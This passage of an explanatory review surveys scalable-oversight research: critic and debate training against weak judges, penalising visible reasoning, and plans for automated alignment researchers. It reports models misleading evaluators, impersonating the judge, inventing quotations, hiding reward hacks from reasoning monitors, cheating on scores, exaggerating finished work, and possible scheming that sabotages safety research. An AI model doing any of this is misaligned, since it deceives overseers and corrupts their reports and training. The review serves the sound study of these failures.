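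Before training, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards they were more consistent, and people found their invented evidence more convincing. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read, so people relied more on tests, and the programs often passed all the tests they wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its error was easier to find because the program was easier to read.

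The evaluators hadn't taken part in the training, so the models had learned tricks that worked on people in general. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded a model for being right, it became more accurate, and its mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that errors in the reward caused the models to mislead people.

The researchers also tried to detect the misleading programs from the model's internal activity. A similar method had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but this one did little better than guessing. Results from models built to deceive may therefore not apply to models that learn to mislead by accident.

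The models had about 7 billion parameters, and the evaluators had little time and no AI assistance. The study shows how unassisted evaluation can fail, but not whether critiques would have prevented the failure.

### Adding a critic to the training loop

Early attempts to train models to debate didn't make judges significantly more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was the first to report that such training could. But the debaters had to defend assigned answers, which were wrong half the time, so the study didn't show whether training with debate improves a model's own answers.

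Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in August 2026. Their policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class that hadn't yet had reinforcement learning, and their judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge could solve about 67% of the test problems, which resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. The policy started slightly below that level but soon overtook the judge, which stayed unchanged throughout. Training with a critic went like this:

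1. The policy, acting as the generator, reasons privately about a problem and writes a solution.
2. The same policy, with different instructions, acts as the critic and writes a short critique of the solution.
3. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right.
4. The generator's reward r is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is 1 − r. If six of the eight votes favour the generator, it earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25.

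In the comparison without a critic, the judge saw only the problem and the solution. In a second comparison, the generator's reward depended on the true answers, which shows roughly how well training could have gone with a perfect judge. The researchers measured accuracy against the true answers in all three cases, but used them in the reward only in this one.

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
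|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.63% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.74% |
| True answers | 77.30% |

The critic recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by using a judge instead of the true answers:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45.

The absolute gain is only about two points. The researchers pooled four runs with a critic and three without, and estimated a 99.9% probability that training with a critic reaches the higher peak. They acknowledge that this estimate is overconfident because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The figure for true answers comes from a single run, so the 45% is also uncertain.

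Without a critic, accuracy peaked and then declined as training went on, while the reward kept rising. Accuracy stayed close to its peak when a critic was used, so developers without an answer key would lose little accuracy by training for too long.

The judge's verdicts also stayed reliable for much longer with a critic. The researchers measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient. Let a be the number of right solutions that the judge accepts, b the wrong ones it rejects, c the wrong ones it accepts and d the right ones it rejects. The coefficient is then

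(ab − cd) / √((a + c)(a + d)(b + c)(b + d)).

The Matthews correlation coefficient is 1 for perfect verdicts and about 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that accepts 72 of these and 20 of the 25 wrong ones is 77% accurate but scores only 0.26. A judge that accepts 60 correct solutions and 5 wrong ones is 80% accurate and scores 0.54. The coefficient therefore falls when a judge begins to accept nearly everything, even if the judge's accuracy hardly changes.

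Without a critic, the generator learned to add comments to its solutions that impersonated the judge or a critic, as if someone had already approved the work. About 90% of solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the generator didn't learn to do this, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared that a problem was flawed.

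An experiment with only a fifth of the training problems suggests why such tricks are easy to learn. The policy trained on true answers earned much less reward on new problems than it did with the full set, but the policy trained on the judge's votes lost less. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a trick may fool the judge on every problem, while a mathematical technique helps with only some. If so, even a few exploitable problems in a training set could affect a policy's behaviour on many problems.

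The critic also did better than two simpler remedies. In one, the judge picked the better of two solutions, but the policy exploited this judge even faster. In the other, the policy had to write its solutions in short numbered steps, which should be easier to check. Accuracy peaked lower than in ordinary training and then fell quickly.

The researchers also instructed the generator to give wrong answers. It did so at first, but training soon overrode the instruction, with or without a critic, and accuracy peaked at about the usual level. This is a mild test, because an instruction is much easier to override than a goal the model has learned. Kenton and colleagues add that debate works only if both players try to win. Models that were already seriously misaligned could cooperate to fool the judge.

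### What the critics learned to do

The critics learned to exploit the judge as well. In early runs without a length limit, they wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. The generator's accuracy then collapsed. The researchers restored the balance by penalising critiques over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. They think debate training without such a restriction would by default produce critics that exploit the judge.

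Even with the limit, critics used bold text and capital letters and described minor faults as catastrophic. Some were told to be honest and to confirm correct solutions, but by late in training they rarely did. They behaved the same as critics told only to attack, because both earned reward only when the judge rejected the solution.

The researchers think the training can still work if the critic is dishonest. After training, developers would keep only the generator's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They compare the critic to a lawyer who has to argue one side as strongly as possible. The generator has to write solutions that withstand the critic's unfair attacks, which should make them clearer and more complete.

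Training a generator against a critic only works if the critic's attacks succeed more often against bad solutions than against good ones. If the critic always wins, the generator isn't rewarded for improving. Word limits on the critic cut useful detail as well as empty rhetoric. A critic limited to 150 words may fail to convince the judge of an error that takes 400 words to explain. Longer explanations will probably matter more as the work becomes harder for the judge to understand.

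The critics became less honest when the judge was weaker. The researchers turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than fifty words, so it could rarely solve the problems itself. The critics then mostly invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem, and the judge often believed them.

Letting the generator reply to the critique undid much of this damage. The weak judge's verdicts stayed reliable for longer, and the generator became almost as accurate as it had with the normal judge and a critic. The judge also went back to checking mathematical details. A generator can answer an invented quotation by pointing out that the words aren't in its solution, which even a weak judge can confirm. But allowing replies also led to more capital letters and accusations, so the players hadn't learned to argue honestly.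 A reply made no difference with the normal judge, which already managed without one.

This is some of the best evidence so far that assistance can protect a weaker evaluator during training, but it comes from one type of task, in which every problem has a definite answer. Kenton and colleagues expect that on tasks without a clear right answer, judges will find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones. The judge and the policy were also closely related models, and a person supervising a far more capable AI system might be vulnerable to quite different tricks.

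### Why similar experiments gave different results

In another 2026 experiment, which Kenton and colleagues discuss, Wells and colleagues trained a generator and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. The generator's solutions became more accurate, but the judge became less reliable. The critic learned to harshly condemn every solution, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. When the critic could speak twice, it learned to agree with the solution first and then attack it in its final statement, when the generator could no longer reply.

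The solutions improved while the verdicts got worse. This is possible because the generator can gain from being right as long as the judge rejects right solutions even a little less often than wrong ones. If the judge accepts 20% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones, most right solutions get no reward, but being right still doubles the chance of one.

Wells and colleagues used easier problems than Kenton and colleagues, and their policy could already solve most of them. They limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (about 550 words), which Kenton and colleagues think they did to leave it room to improve. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from learning to solve familiar problems in less space. Kenton and colleagues let their policy reason privately and adjusted all of its weights. They also limited critiques to 150 words, while Wells and colleagues' critics could write several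 times as much.

In both experiments, the solutions improved and the critics tried to manipulate the judge, but only one experiment's restrictions kept the critics from winning too often. Developers would have to find suitable restrictions for each new judge and task, and without known answers it would be hard to tell whether they had succeeded.

In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment studied the same question without training a model. It had a model write 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution. After reading each critique, a weaker model estimated the probability that the solution was right. To imitate training, the researchers favoured the critiques that lowered this estimate most, and then the solutions that kept the highest estimates despite those critiques.

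They could vary the strength of this selection separately for each player. If someone draws n solutions at random from a pool of N, with replacement, and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance of ending up with the solution that ranks k-th from the bottom is

(k/N)^n − ((k − 1)/N)^n.

With 50 solutions and ten draws, the top solution's chance is 1 − (49/50)^10, or about 18%, compared with 2% for a single draw.

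The researchers applied this to 28 programming problems, visual puzzles and formal proofs. When they selected solutions by the judge's opinion alone, accuracy rose by about 20 points on the puzzles but fell on the programming problems, even as the judge became more convinced. Adding a critic reduced the harm on programming problems and proofs. Letting the solver reply helped further on programming problems and puzzles but lowered accuracy on the proofs.

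However, the most damaging of ten critiques worked only about as well as an ordinary one. This may not conflict with Kenton and colleagues' finding that critics helped only if they trained alongside the generator. Choosing the best of ten answers can only find answers that a model already gives fairly often. Long training can produce answers that the model would almost never have given before, including tricks that work on every problem, and a fixed critic may fail only after such training. Arcadia Alignment makes a similar point, and its data were too noisy to rule out a small benefit from selecting critiques.

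A better critique mattered when it contained a counterexample. In one problem, a piece moves at random along the branches of a tree until it has visited every point, and the proposed solution was a formula. When one critique reported that the formula fitted all of the several small cases tested, the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being right. The estimate fell to zero when another critique claimed that the formula failed in one case.

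In that case, the piece starts in the middle of three points in a row. Its first move takes it to one end. After that, it has a one-in-two chance of reaching the other end every two moves, so the average total is 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 moves. The formula gives 6, so it is wrong. But the successful critique gave the answer as 4, and the unsuccessful one gave it as 6. The judge reached the right verdict by believing a calculation that was also wrong. Training on such verdicts would reward critics for confidently announcing a counterexample, whether or not their arithmetic was right.

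These critics could not reason privately before writing, so they sometimes raised several false objections before finding a real one, and by then the judge may have stopped believing them. Kenton and colleagues' critics could reason privately without limit. A critic's knowledge helps only if the judge checks the critic's claims, which Elasky and colleagues also found in work that involved no training.

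### Training on critiques instead of verdicts

Developers could also use a weak model's comments without asking it for a verdict. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a weaker model comment on a stronger model's answer, which the stronger model then revised. The comment could simply suggest checking a special case or a condition that the answer had overlooked, without giving a solution or identifying the exact mistake.

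The comments helped even before any training. On a test of following instructions, the stronger model's score rose from 61.6% to 72.1%. On 60 competition mathematics problems, of which the weaker model could solve only 40%, the stronger model's score rose from 71.7% to 75.0%, or two more problems. On difficult science questions, it rose from 50.5% to 52.0%. Part of these gains may come from the second attempt, since the stronger model could have corrected some mistakes even without a comment.

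The quality of the comments mattered. Without comments, at least one of 16 attempts at each science question was right 83.8% of the time. This rose to 92.4% with comments that had turned a wrong answer into a right one, but it was 83.3% with comments that had turned a right answer into a wrong one.

The researchers then trained the stronger model to do without the comments:

1. The stronger model writes several answers to a question, and the weaker model comments on each.
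2. The stronger model revises each answer in light of the comment.
3. The researchers keep a comment only if the revised answer is correct and the comment is relevant and useful.
4. The stronger model learns to predict, without seeing the comment, the words it would have been likely to write if it had seen it.
5. The process starts again with new answers, so the weaker model can comment on the mistakes that remain.

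The stronger model improved over successive rounds on tests of reasoning and alignment. Training did not reward it for impressing the weaker model, so it had no incentive to learn persuasive tricks, which is an advantage over training on a weak judge's verdicts.

But the filter in the third step requires known correct answers, even though Jin and colleagues present the method as a way to supervise models when reliable labels are unavailable. If nobody knew the answers, someone would have to judge which revisions were improvements, and that person's mistakes would affect the policy's training, much as they do in ordinary RLHF.

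### Penalising what the evaluator can read

An evaluator can look for reward hacking in the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, because models sometimes mention their shortcuts there. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, a generator told to give wrong answers sometimes wrote that it was supposed to. Penalising a policy whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut can teach it to stop mentioning shortcuts without teaching it to stop taking them.

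Google accidentally trained a policy against oversight in a small run that didn't contribute to any released model. A penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

| Change during training | Result |
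|---|---|
| Use of words associated with reward hacking | Fell by 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who only searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, while the solutions themselves showed more signs of hacking. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, became 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the penalty probably caused the change.

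Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The same danger applies to AI assistants that take part in training. Kenton and colleagues hid the generator's private reasoning from both the critic and the judge. A critic that could quote this reasoning would probably catch more mistakes at first, but each mistake caught this way would lower the generator's reward, so the generator would learn to leave the evidence out of its reasoning.

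## How far assisted evaluation needs to reach

An evaluation method can be useful even if it eventually stops working. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike accepts that recursive reward modelling won't scale indefinitely, but argues that it only has to work until people can use it to supervise AI systems that do research on making AI act as people intend (alignment research). These AI researchers can then help find a replacement for it.

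### Aiming for an automated researcher

Leike calls the goal a minimal viable product, meaning an automated researcher that helps people make faster progress on alignment. In 2023 he told Filan that OpenAI planned to train a roughly human-level one and then ask it to work out how to align superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person).

Such a system should be easier to supervise than a general-purpose one. It doesn't need to know much about biology or human society, and it can work without internet access. It doesn't have to pursue goals over long periods, so nobody has to judge it by what happens years later. But people need to check its research with particular care, because the results would influence how developers build the next generation of AI, and a malicious system could use them to gain power.

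The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a further argument for this route. If people alone could work out how to align a superintelligence, they could also do it with help from AI researchers as good as the best human ones, because that would be like hiring more people. Building those researchers is also no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, since an aligned superintelligence could do their job. This is a good reason to aim for the researchers first, but it doesn't show that either route will succeed, and Carlsmith acknowledges that even unlimited human-level research may not be enough.

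The limited goal also narrows the capability gap. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of untrained online workers could judge new research in string theory, even if they divided up the task and listened to AI systems debate the research. Experts judging far superhuman alignment research might be in the same position. But experts judging an AI researcher at their own level are more like scientists reviewing a colleague's work. Scientists, though, often have good evidence that a colleague is trying to do good research and not just to impress them. Without such evidence about an AI system, experts have to rely more on the work itself.

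### Using each generation to judge the next

One human-level researcher couldn't supervise a superintelligence directly, so the plan has to proceed in steps. Bowkis and colleagues describe a typical version before criticising it. Developers build a series of increasingly capable agents. Many copies of Agent N work with people on how to align its successor, Agent N+1. Together they produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates

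P(Agent N+1 is not scheming | evidence).

Agent N helps developers estimate the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming, meaning that it is not covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is high enough, developers deploy Agent N+1, which then helps assess Agent N+2. The hope is that if the gap between successive agents is small, Agent N can do the extra research needed to assess its successor.

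For a step to work, developers have to establish four things:

1. Agent N isn't scheming, since a scheming agent could sabotage the research. For the first agent, they have to establish this without an earlier agent's help.
2. Agent N and the human researchers have found a way to align Agent N+1.
3. The estimate for Agent N+1 is accurate and shows a low risk.
4. People and agents will be able to assess Agent N+1's research well enough to produce an accurate estimate for Agent N+2.

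If the fourth condition fails, the plan would have to stop even if Agent N+1 were perfectly honest, because nobody could tell whether its research on Agent N+2 was right. An inaccurate estimate is more dangerous than a failed search for an alignment method, because developers may believe they have succeeded when the estimate is wrong, whereas they would know if the search had failed.

### Which research people can judge

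Carlsmith divides research into three kinds according to how people evaluate it:

| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Example in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | See whether a measurement improved | Making a model flatter its users less often |
| Normal science | Run experiments and test predictions | Studying how training changes a model's behaviour |
| Conceptual research | Think and argue about it | Identifying a danger that nobody can yet test for |

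People have a good record of judging normal science. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* adds that alignment researchers have better access to what they study than biologists do, because they can change any part of a model and quickly repeat the experiment. People have a weaker record of judging conceptual research, and disagreements persist in fields such as philosophy and politics. But a conceptual advance can be easy to evaluate if it makes testable predictions, as Einstein's theory of relativity did.

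Carlsmith therefore suggests automating experimental research first and using it to improve the evaluation of conceptual research. For example, researchers could plant errors in philosophical arguments and see whether assisted evaluators find them. They could also ask AI systems to predict the future of a simulated civilisation, then run the simulation and check the predictions.

Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build an automated researcher without needing major conceptual advances that nobody can test. But showing that the researcher is safe is partly a conceptual task, because someone has to combine many experimental results into a judgement about how it will behave in new situations. Engineers make a similar judgement about the safety of a new rocket or nuclear reactor, but they understand how those machines work much better than anyone understands how AI systems work.

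### How honest agents could give false assurance

Bowkis and colleagues argue that this final judgement could be badly wrong even if no agent is scheming. They use Leike's 2024 distinction between crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, and fuzzy tasks, which don't. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. For example, people can easily tell whether a picture shows a bus, even though the exact criteria are hard to define. The dangerous tasks are those that people systematically misjudge.

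A safety assessment depends on several tasks that may be like this. Researchers can't safely give a powerful AI system the chance to cause a catastrophe and see what it does, so they have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much the results reveal about the real system. They also have to combine studies that may share a false assumption, and decide which questions to study.

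Human researchers get these things wrong too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why mistakes in AI-written research may be harder to find. Training favours mistakes that reviewers miss, and some of these are unlike any that people make. Agents can also produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry. A method for aligning superintelligence may depend on unfamiliar concepts, or on patterns learned from huge amounts of data, so people may not be able to follow the argument at all.

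AI assistants could help when a mistake is unusual or reviewers are in a hurry, but they can do much less when people can't follow the argument. That problem should be rarer with a human-level AI researcher, so it is a stronger objection to the later steps of the plan than to the first.

Bowkis and colleagues don't measure whether AI-written research contains more hidden mistakes than human research after review, but they propose experiments that could help answer this question. In one, a team prompts an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team uses AI assistance to try to find them.

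### Why trial and error may not work

Scientists often correct bad judgements by acting on them and seeing what goes wrong. Charlie Griffin of UK AISI explains in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026) why this may not work for alignment. The more directly a test measures what people care about, the riskier it tends to be.

A company that wants an AI system to make money could reward it for profits in a simulated trading account, then in a real account, and finally for raising the value of a whole company. Each test is more direct than the last and more expensive to fail, but the company can probably survive a few failures and learn from them. Profits can even provide feedback on work with no clear measure of quality, such as a document about the company's culture. Similarly, a good idea for making AI more capable should eventually improve benchmark scores.

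The direct test of an alignment method is to build a superintelligence with it and see whether the system turns against people. If it does, there may be no second attempt. A safe alternative is to ask whether the research looks good to reviewers, but training on their approval would favour research that merely looks good. Griffin thinks much depends on whether researchers can find tests between these extremes. If they can't, AI could speed up work on capabilities much more than work on alignment, even if alignment is solvable in principle.

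### What experience with current models leaves open

Developers have become better at aligning the models they sell, but this may not show that they can align much more capable ones. Evan Hubinger makes this case in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which he adapted in 2025 from a document for colleagues at Anthropic. He considers most current models fairly well aligned. But people could still understand what those models were doing by reading it, and the misaligned ones often revealed their intentions in their written reasoning. Developers could therefore see what was wrong, try a remedy and check whether it had worked. They had yet to face systems whose work was too complex to check. (The 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis came later, and a computer could check it.)

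Hubinger worries about training models on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business. These tasks reward a model for gathering money and influence, and extensive training on them could produce an agent with long-term goals of its own. Such an agent would have a reason to behave well during training so that developers don't change its goals. Developers who judged it only by results would have no reason to correct it. In early 2024 Hubinger put the chance that this would become a catastrophic problem at 20–25%, and it still concerns him more than the other threats he discussed.

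Hubinger supports building automated researchers but thinks people have to keep working on the hard problems themselves. People may have to solve some of those problems just to align the automated researchers, and a race between companies may leave these systems too little time to solve the rest. People who haven't worked on a problem will also struggle to tell whether an AI system is making progress on it.

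If people can't check whether a model is aligned after training, they need to be confident in the training method beforehand. Hubinger expects the best evidence to come from trying the method on "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately make misaligned in ways they can detect. But someone still has to judge whether a method that works on model organisms will work on the real system, and Bowkis and colleagues distrust that kind of judgement.

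### How much of the research has checkable results

Leike, who now works at Anthropic, updated his position in January 2026 in *Alignment is not solved*. He reports little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although his team's scalable oversight research focused on them for much of 2025. The team's best guess is that reasoning doesn't help with the fuzzy tasks for which it has answers, so its methods can't improve performance on them.

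Leike is nevertheless more optimistic about alignment than ever, because he thinks automated research may not depend on solving this problem. Researchers can already measure progress in several areas, for example by having one AI system try to provoke bad behaviour from a model and another score the result. Leike says decisions that require research taste (a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing) take up very little of the team's time. Agents that lack taste can try many ideas and repeat the most interesting experiments. People also know this field well enough to understand what a human-level researcher is doing.

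There is good evidence that agents can do the measurable part. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception and flattery. The best methods worked on all ten, including on tests the agents hadn't seen. They also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on the seven kinds those researchers had made proposals for. The comparison favoured the agents because they could try about 150 methods for each problem, while the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas.

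But fuzzy decisions also affect measurable work. Bowkis and colleagues point out that an agent testing a model for bad behaviour has to decide what to look for, how to set up the situation and how to interpret what happens. Chen and colleagues had to decide how much damage to a model's other abilities they would accept. They rejected a method only if the damage was statistically significant, and their tests were small enough that a drop of less than about 11 points could pass. The winning methods lowered instruction-following scores in all ten cases, by around 10 to 12 points in five. Each drop alone could have been chance, but it is suspicious that all ten scores fell.

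The time researchers spend on fuzzy decisions is therefore a poor measure of how much depends on them. A team might run experiments for a year and then decide in one afternoon that the results justify deploying a new system. If that decision is wrong, the quality of the experiments may not matter.

### Whether success on checkable tasks carries over

Developers could train agents on tasks they can check and hope the skills carry over to tasks they can't. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of training an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it learns to design better ones. If the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent may learn the wrong thing. Developers also can't tell whether the training worked unless they can judge the new designs.

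Carlsmith is more hopeful that researchers can learn how AI behaviour carries over from easy problems to harder ones. They could train a model on easy problems, test it on several levels of harder problems that they can still check, and use the pattern to predict how it will do on problems they can't check. This works only if the model isn't scheming, because a scheming model could behave well only on the problems that people can check.

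A study from April 2026 gives some evidence about methods carrying over. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to find better ways of training a strong model using only a weaker model's answers. They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

(strong model's score − weak model's score) / (best possible score − weak model's score).

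The best possible score is what the strong model achieves when it trains on the true answers. If the weak model scores 60%, the strong model scores 75% and the best possible score is 80%, the strong model has recovered three quarters of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap on a task of choosing the better of two chatbot replies. The agents recovered 0.97 within five days. The agents' best method recovered 0.94 on mathematics but only 0.47 on code, and another successful method worsened the results on code. When the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, it made no significant difference.

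Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) explains that if methods like these worked across many subjects, developers could use them to train agents to evaluate fuzzy tasks, such as planning a research project. The results so far are too uneven to rely on for that.

The agents also cheated in ways that Wen and colleagues hadn't expected. Some worked out the true answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether their score rose. The researchers caught this, and they could still understand the agents' ideas in far less time than it would have taken to come up with them. They expect the ideas to become harder to understand if agents are rewarded only for results.

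Good behaviour on easy tasks may not carry over to hard ones. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI systems that exaggerate what they have done and claim to have finished when they haven't, mostly on larger and harder tasks. The evidence is one researcher's experience, not a controlled study. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) also rejects the view that current models are aligned well enough to take over alignment research.

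### Whether small steps keep errors small

Chen and colleagues tested something close to one step of the plan. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which hadn't yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best resulting model scored 65% on an automated test of alignment, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

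This is an impressive result for a weaker model, but it covers only part of a step. Sonnet 5 worked towards a score on the same kind of test the researchers used to measure its success, and it didn't have to decide whether the new model was safe to deploy. A single step also can't show whether mistakes build up over many steps.

Suppose each safety assessment contains one new hidden error, plus r errors for every one in the previous assessment. The number of errors in successive assessments is then

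E(N+1) = r × E(N) + 1.

Starting from none, there are about 2 errors after ten generations if r is 0.5, 10 if r is 1, and 26 if r is 1.2. So errors stay rare if each generation corrects most of what it inherits, but they multiply if later research builds on them. For example, a faulty measure of honesty could distort the results of every study that uses it. As with nested oversight, each step may go better if it is smaller, but more steps are needed. Smaller steps also won't lower r if each agent shares the blind spots of the one before.

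A small gain in capability could also cause a large change in behaviour. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to interfere with its own training. Every study that assumed it couldn't do this would become unreliable at the same time. Leike expects a smoother transition. In *Alignment is not solved*, he argues that automated researchers will emerge through many small improvements to existing models, so developers can improve their safeguards along the way.

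Leike's argument is more convincing for the first automated researcher than for its successors, because human experts can read and correct the first one's work. Once agents are better than people at alignment research, people will increasingly depend on earlier agents to find mistakes. Researchers could test whether that works by hiding errors in the first agent's research and seeing whether the third or fourth agent corrects them or builds on them.
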